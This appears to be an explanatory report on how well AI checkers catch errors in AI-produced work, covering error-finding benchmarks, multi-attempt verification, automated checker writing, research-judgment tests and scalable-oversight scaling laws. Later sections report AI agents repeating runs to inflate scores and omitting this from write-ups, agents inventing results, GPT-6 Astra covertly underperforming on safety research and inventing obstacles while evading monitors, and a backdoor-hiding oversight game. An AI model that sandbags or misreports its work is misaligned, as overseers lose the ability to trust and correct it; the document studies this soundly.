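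Citation checks can't reveal a faulty proof or a miscalculated result. Researchers measure how well AI reviewers find such errors by testing them on papers with known mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that their authors acknowledged or that led to retractions.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested two methods on 26 of these papers, which had 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT splits a paper into parts, uses more compute on the difficult ones, and has a separate agent examine each part with the whole paper as context. Another agent combines the reports and uses web search to catch invented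 references.

The test had only 29 errors, so PAT's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 97%. The errors were also public before the test, and the model may have seen some of the corrections in training.

Jayaram and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for these papers, but they surveyed authors who had used an earlier version of PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences. Only 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, though over 90% at both found it mostly or very helpful. At the machine learning conference, 35% said PAT had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix.

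In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how often a checker built on GPT-5 raised false alarms and how often it missed errors. One model call looked for errors and another tried to remove false alarms. People confirmed 263 of the 316 reported errors (83.2%). But when the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, the checker caught only 60%.

The 316 reports came from 60 papers, or about five per paper. At ten minutes per report, sorting them would take nearly an hour per paper. Most of the errors were minor, but the checker marked some as substantive, including 62 of the 86 confirmed errors that people judged substantive. A reader in a hurry could start with the marked errors.

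False alarms are more common in error reports about mathematics than in those about general issues. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on papers without planted errors. For most reviewers, under 10% of error reports were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of reports about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of reports about general issues. Mathematical reports are also among the hardest for a non-specialist to judge true or false.

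A yes-or-no verdict on a whole paper is much less useful than a list of specific errors. When *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors", Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them. Those answers may have been correct, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one error in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers. But a verdict that is the same for nearly every paper doesn't help readers decide which ones to trust.

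Automated checkers have trouble spotting missing material here too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and found that every system struggled with errors of omission. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, but the result is consistent with the German example, where the report reached a false conclusion because it left out a cost.

### Comparing ten attempts

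Having the agent do a task several times can expose omissions, because another attempt may include what the first one missed. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares ten attempts at the same task claim by claim. The same model writes and checks the attempts. When checking, it has the task's source files, tools for searching and recalculating, and 18 written guides to checking and correcting different kinds of work, but it can't see the reference answers or the grading criteria.

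Their example is a task that asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts use a draft of the financial report and give $100 million, while a third uses the final version and gives $120 million. VeriHarness handles this in three stages:

1. A "disagreement resolver" investigates claims on which the attempts differ. It finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so the figure should be 120 million.
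2. A "consensus challenger" looks for mistakes in claims that all the attempts share. It finds from the source file that the currency should be euros, not dollars.
3. The model starts a new conversation, reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

Both kinds of investigation are necessary because agreement between attempts is weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. On 917 points, the ten attempts either all gave the same answer or all omitted the point, and they were wrong 34% of the time. On the other 775 points, where the attempts differed, the most common answer was right only 47% of the time, but at least one attempt was right 74% of the time.

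VeriHarness improved the results on all five benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own scoring method, with a maximum of 100.

| Type of work | Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | Gemini with VeriHarness | Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt | Claude with VeriHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, law and consulting (APEX-Agents) | 48.1 | 54.8 | 35.8 | 47.5 |
| Documents and files (Workspace-Bench Lite) | 56.5 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 67.3 |
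| Code patches, office files and web pages (WorkBuddy Bench) | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 83.7 |
| Business spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench 2) | 27.3 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 34.3 |
| Tasks from 35 office occupations (JobBench) | 30.9 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 47.6 |

VeriHarness gained just over six points on average for each model, compared with less than one point for majority voting. But it was still far from perfect at recognizing good work. When it only chose among the ten attempts, without correcting them, it achieved less than a third of the gain possible from always choosing the best one.

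Choosing among the attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and the version with corrections cost about three times as much. Producing the attempts cost more. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40. That is cheap compared with an hour of a professional's time, but it is ten times the cost of a single attempt.

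Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model as writer and checker, to show how much the procedure adds without help from a stronger model. But ten attempts by one model can all miss the same things. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing among Claude's attempts gained 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed and only 0.6 when they agreed. A model from another developer might flag some of the shared errors, but the researchers didn't test that.

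In the German example, even one attempt that included shipping from the United States would create a disagreement, which VeriHarness could settle by looking up the shipping rates. If all ten attempts used the German retailer's €20, there would be no disagreement, and the challenger would have to raise the question of where that retailer ships from.

VeriHarness also doesn't estimate how likely the finished document is to be right. It records its evidence and lists the claims it couldn't settle, which gives a person a place to start checking, but a document with no unsettled claims can still be wrong.

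### Re-running spreadsheets and data analyses

Spreadsheets had the lowest scores in the table, even with VeriHarness, though they should be easier to check than reports because a program can recalculate every cell. Recalculation shows that a formula produces the value in the cell, but not that it is the right formula. If a cell labeled "growth, 2020–2025" uses the 2021 column by mistake, recalculating it will give the same wrong answer.

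When Zhang and colleagues let Claude add to the library by studying its failures, it wrote a check that looks for this kind of mistake by comparing the period in the label with the columns in the formula. It also learned to avoid the common error of treating a recalculation as confirmation because it matches the other attempts. On the APEX-Agents tasks, the challenger sometimes accepted an answer that all ten attempts had got wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step.

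Re-running a data analysis from the raw data has the same limits. It can expose a copying mistake, an invented result or code that doesn't work, but it repeats any bad decision about which data to use. The automated part of this check is getting easier. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reproduce published research far better than models did two years ago.

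### When AI systems do the research

Kirgis and colleagues also tested whether agents could do original research. They took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, and one script could reproduce every result in a paper. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drawn broad conclusions from them. One reviewer called it a basic fallacy to conclude from a few failed tests that "nothing works." The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have affected their scores, but a repeat of one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

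In a trial with a measurable goal, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also overstated how new and useful their methods were.

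Automated checks could have found many of the faults in the two trials:

| Fault | Check that could find it |
|---|---|
| Repeating training runs until the score rose by chance | Run the final method several more times and compare the average |
| Leaving the repeats out of the write-up | Compare the write-up with the log of runs |
| Presenting an existing method as new | Search earlier papers and compare the methods |
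| Ignoring slower training, which cut Sol's gain from 35% of the human method's to 15% | Compare the methods at equal training time |
| Exceeding the conference's page limit | Count the pages |
| Using hand-picked examples | Ask an AI reviewer, which did find this fault |
| Dropping a good idea after a weak test | No reliable check |

Several of these checks need the logs or the code, because the finished paper doesn't contain the evidence. Someone also has to think of the checks in advance. A program can easily compare methods at equal training time, but only after a person has decided that speed matters.

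Checking results against the logs already works in some cases. In Kirgis and colleagues' trials, assistant agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the experts later criticized. But they listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether it could recognize a good paper. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

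Newer models haven't removed the need for people to judge such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Human judgment of research is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because the review took days and required experts on each question. The agents had worked for six days.

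## Will checking tools improve as fast as the systems they check?

Catch rates measured on today's checkers may soon be out of date, because the checkers are improving too. In the half-life model, a constant catch rate is enough as long as tasks grow no faster than the task horizon. But a better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to find, and a checker may have to improve just to keep catching the same share.

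### Why checkers should get better and cheaper

The models that write code also check it by writing tests, proofs and reviews, so progress at one task should help with the other. In Yang and colleagues' study of pull requests, Claude Opus 5 missed just over half as many known bugs as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier.

Prices are falling as well. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, while the task horizon grows roughly tenfold. If the price of AI reviews fell at that rate, reviewing a 270-hour task, which costs $810 today, would cost about $62 in a year. That is less than the $81 it costs to review a 27-hour task today. The machine cost of checking could therefore stay flat even per task. This assumes that reviews of the same quality would still be good enough for longer tasks, but reviewers miss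 more bugs in larger changes.

AI has improved quickly at finding security flaws, which is one kind of checking. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest in which AI systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. The systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and more than three-quarters in the 2025 final. In the final, they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The two rounds used different programs, so some of the rise may come from the choice of flaws.

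### Can AI write a checker for each task?

Most real tasks don't come with a checker, and writing one takes human time. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this step. A coding agent receives the task and its starting files or database, and writes a program to grade other agents' later attempts as pass or fail. The agent sees no correct solution and no attempts, because nobody has tried the task yet.

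Veritas gives the agent three kinds of help:

- **A list of the evidence the checker will receive.** An agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it, so the instructions tell the checker to trust the database over the conversation.
- **A library of 19,603 rules for finance, law, airlines and banking.** These cover requirements that a task description may leave out, such as how many free bags a member can take.
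- **Nine principles for writing checkers.** For example, a checker should judge results instead of methods, and should fail an attempt that does nothing.

Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with official ones, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error. These are the results for Veritas and seven ordinary coding agents, all running on the model GLM-5.2:

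| Type of task | Veritas | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 0.548 | 0.474 |

If half the attempts were correct and the checker passed half the attempts, 0.787 would mean agreement on about 89% of attempts and 0.726 on about 86%. The last two rows are the fairer test because Zhang and colleagues developed Veritas using tasks from the first two benchmarks. Most attempts were artificial, such as a correct solution with one file corrupted, and real mistakes may be harder to judge.

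One task was to write a program that locates damage in a plate. An ordinary agent's checker tested only whether the program accepted the right inputs and returned the right kind of output, so it passed a dummy program that always returned "the center". The checker from Veritas placed damage at known points and rejected the dummy program.

The seven ordinary agents all used the same model but scored from 0.16 to 0.73 on the customer service tasks, so better software around a model can improve checking without a better model. A stronger model doesn't guarantee a better checker. Veritas scored lower with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GLM-5.2 on all three benchmarks that had enough results to report, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it produced no checkers for 47 banking tasks. Each result comes from a single run.

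The checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An agent could waste a lot of effort repairing work that was already correct, and a person would have to step in to stop it.

Improving Veritas also depended on having official verdicts to compare with. Over 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed a change, and the team kept it only if agreement with those verdicts rose, which left four changes. A company with a new kind of task has no official verdicts, so it can't use this process until people have judged some attempts.

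### Training improves what it can score

Reinforcement learning is best suited to tasks that a machine can score, and much of AI's recent progress has been on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, but had too little earlier data to rule acceleration out.

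Some checking can be scored, such as whether a reviewer finds a planted bug or whether a suspected security flaw crashes the program. Training can improve these skills directly. Deciding whether a specification matches what a customer wanted usually can't be scored, because there is no known answer to compare against. If this kind of judgment improves more slowly than coding, people will have to do more of it as agents do more work.

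METR tested models' judgment in November 2026 by having them design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did. But in METR's own report, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

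The two accounts are compatible, because an evaluation design can be borderline acceptable and still not be worth using. METR rated the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports the same ratings, although the summary above his article says that no model cleared the bar. So the models have improved from a low starting point, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how quickly.

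The argument test probably uses the collection described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which METR (2026) included among five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The collection contains 951 critiques of written positions on subjects such as ethics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on several qualities, including whether it is correct, how strong it is, and how central its target is to the position. To do well, a model has to recognize which objections matter, because a critique can be correct and clear but attack a side issue, just as a code reviewer can correctly point out a badly named variable but miss a bug that loses data.

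### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark uses only labels they gave with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels on 77% of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

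With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The margin of error is too large to conclude that newer models are worse, but there is no sign that they are better.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the worry that training against automated scores doesn't improve judgment.

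Nobody carried out both proposals to see which was more useful, so *TASTE* measures only agreement with experts, who may be wrong. One reader of the version on the online forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' preferences with what researchers chose to do next, using 80 pairs of possible next steps built from 19 recent machine learning papers. The models often disagreed with the researchers but agreed with each other, and they leaned toward scaling up or generalizing the existing work. The researchers may not have made the best choice either. But if several models share a preference, a panel of them will be no better than one model at noticing when that preference is mistaken.

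A larger benchmark could show whether models are getting better at such judgments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals labeled with conference reviewers' soundness scores. With that many proposals, the margin of error on a model's accuracy would be at most about three percentage points.

The results are very different when experiments supply the score. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and used the same coding agent to run every model's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, slightly faster than the task horizon. Judgment can evidently improve quickly when each decision soon leads to a measurable result. Choosing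 between two written proposals doesn't provide that feedback, nor does deciding whether a shop's refund policy is what its owner intended.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Checkers could keep up more easily if judging an answer is simpler than producing it. Yuda Song and colleagues measured this in *Mind the Gap* (2024) by having a model answer a question many times and then rate its own answers. The "generation-verification gap" is the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the answers the model rates highly. For example, if 40% of all answers are right and 55% of the highly rated ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points.

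They also divided the gap by the room for improvement, which gives 15/60 = 25% here. With some rating methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. Bigger models therefore gained more from checking their own answers, at least on mathematics. On factual questions there was almost no gap. A model that can't name a book's author is unlikely to pick out the right name among its guesses.

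*Variation in Verification* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied the writer and the checker separately. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but weak writers' errors were easier to detect than strong writers' errors. When a company upgrades both its writer and its checker, the checker improves but the errors become harder to detect, so a catch rate measured on last year's code may be too high for this year's.

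### When the checker is weaker than the writer

People may eventually have to rely on checkers that are weaker than the systems they check, for example because they don't trust the strongest model. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

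In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a contest between two players. They rated each player on the Elo scale used in chess. If the checker's rating is C and the other system's is W, the checker wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400)).

Equal ratings give the checker a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%.

A model's rating in a particular contest depends on its general ability. Plotted against that ability, the rating is flat at first because weak models can't play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability stops helping. The checker and its opponent have separate curves in each contest. As both sides improve equally, checking gets easier if the checker's line is steeper than its opponent's and harder if it is less steep.

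Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to several games. They then calculated how often a chain of checkers would succeed, in which a trusted model approves a slightly stronger one, which approves the next. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first checker, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a game where one model hides a backdoor in a program and another has to find it.

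These games assume that the stronger system is trying to win. Nobody is hiding an honest mistake, so everyday checking should be easier than in these games. A team can also choose a checker as strong as the writer, though the two may then make the same mistakes.

### Will models do their best work as checkers?

A model that can find faults may still not do so. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as research on improving AI capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

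OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks refusing openly would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

GPT-6 Astra held back on research tasks, which doesn't show that it reviews code carelessly. But people want to use models to build better checkers, and some of that work resembles those tasks. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behavior.

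In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models for deliberate sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part. A refusal delays the work, but the person in charge knows about it, whereas a reviewer that gives up without saying so returns the same clean report as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

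One way to detect this is to plant known faults in the work and count how many the checker reports. A team could be 95% confident that the catch rate was above 98.6% if the checker found all of about 214 planted faults. The team could run that test once for each new checker, whatever the length of its tasks. The result would be misleading if the checking model recognized the planted faults and spent more effort on them than on real ones.

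### Which growth rates can be compared?

Most measures of AI ability lack the units needed to compare rates of improvement. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not how many times better, because a small rise in score may reflect a small or a very large gain in ability. Fithian found that even task length is an uneven scale.

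The half-life model gives one way to compare gains in checking with gains in writing, because reliability in the model depends on the miss rate multiplied by L/H. Either halving the miss rate or doubling the horizon therefore allows tasks twice as long at the same reliability. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 2.6-fold in five months. Claude Opus 4.6 missed known bugs at about 1.9 times the rate of Claude Opus 5. By this measure, the reviewer improved more slowly than the writers, but the two gains multiply, so tasks could become almost five times as long without becoming less reliable.

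That estimate is based on two models from one company and on code written mostly by people, so it doesn't show how well a new model catches errors in code written by an equally new model.

False alarms have no clear trend. In Mahmud's test on hardware designs, OpenAI's newer model rejected fewer correct designs than its older one, but Google's newer model rejected more.

Most other checkers have no measured growth rate to compare. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists scaling laws for automated monitoring as something METR still aimed to establish. Static analyzers, AI-written tests and checkers for long reports also lack repeated measurements on the same faults over several years.

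Such measurements get more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. To measure a checker's catch rate on the same tasks, other experts would also have to find the faults in each finished piece of work.
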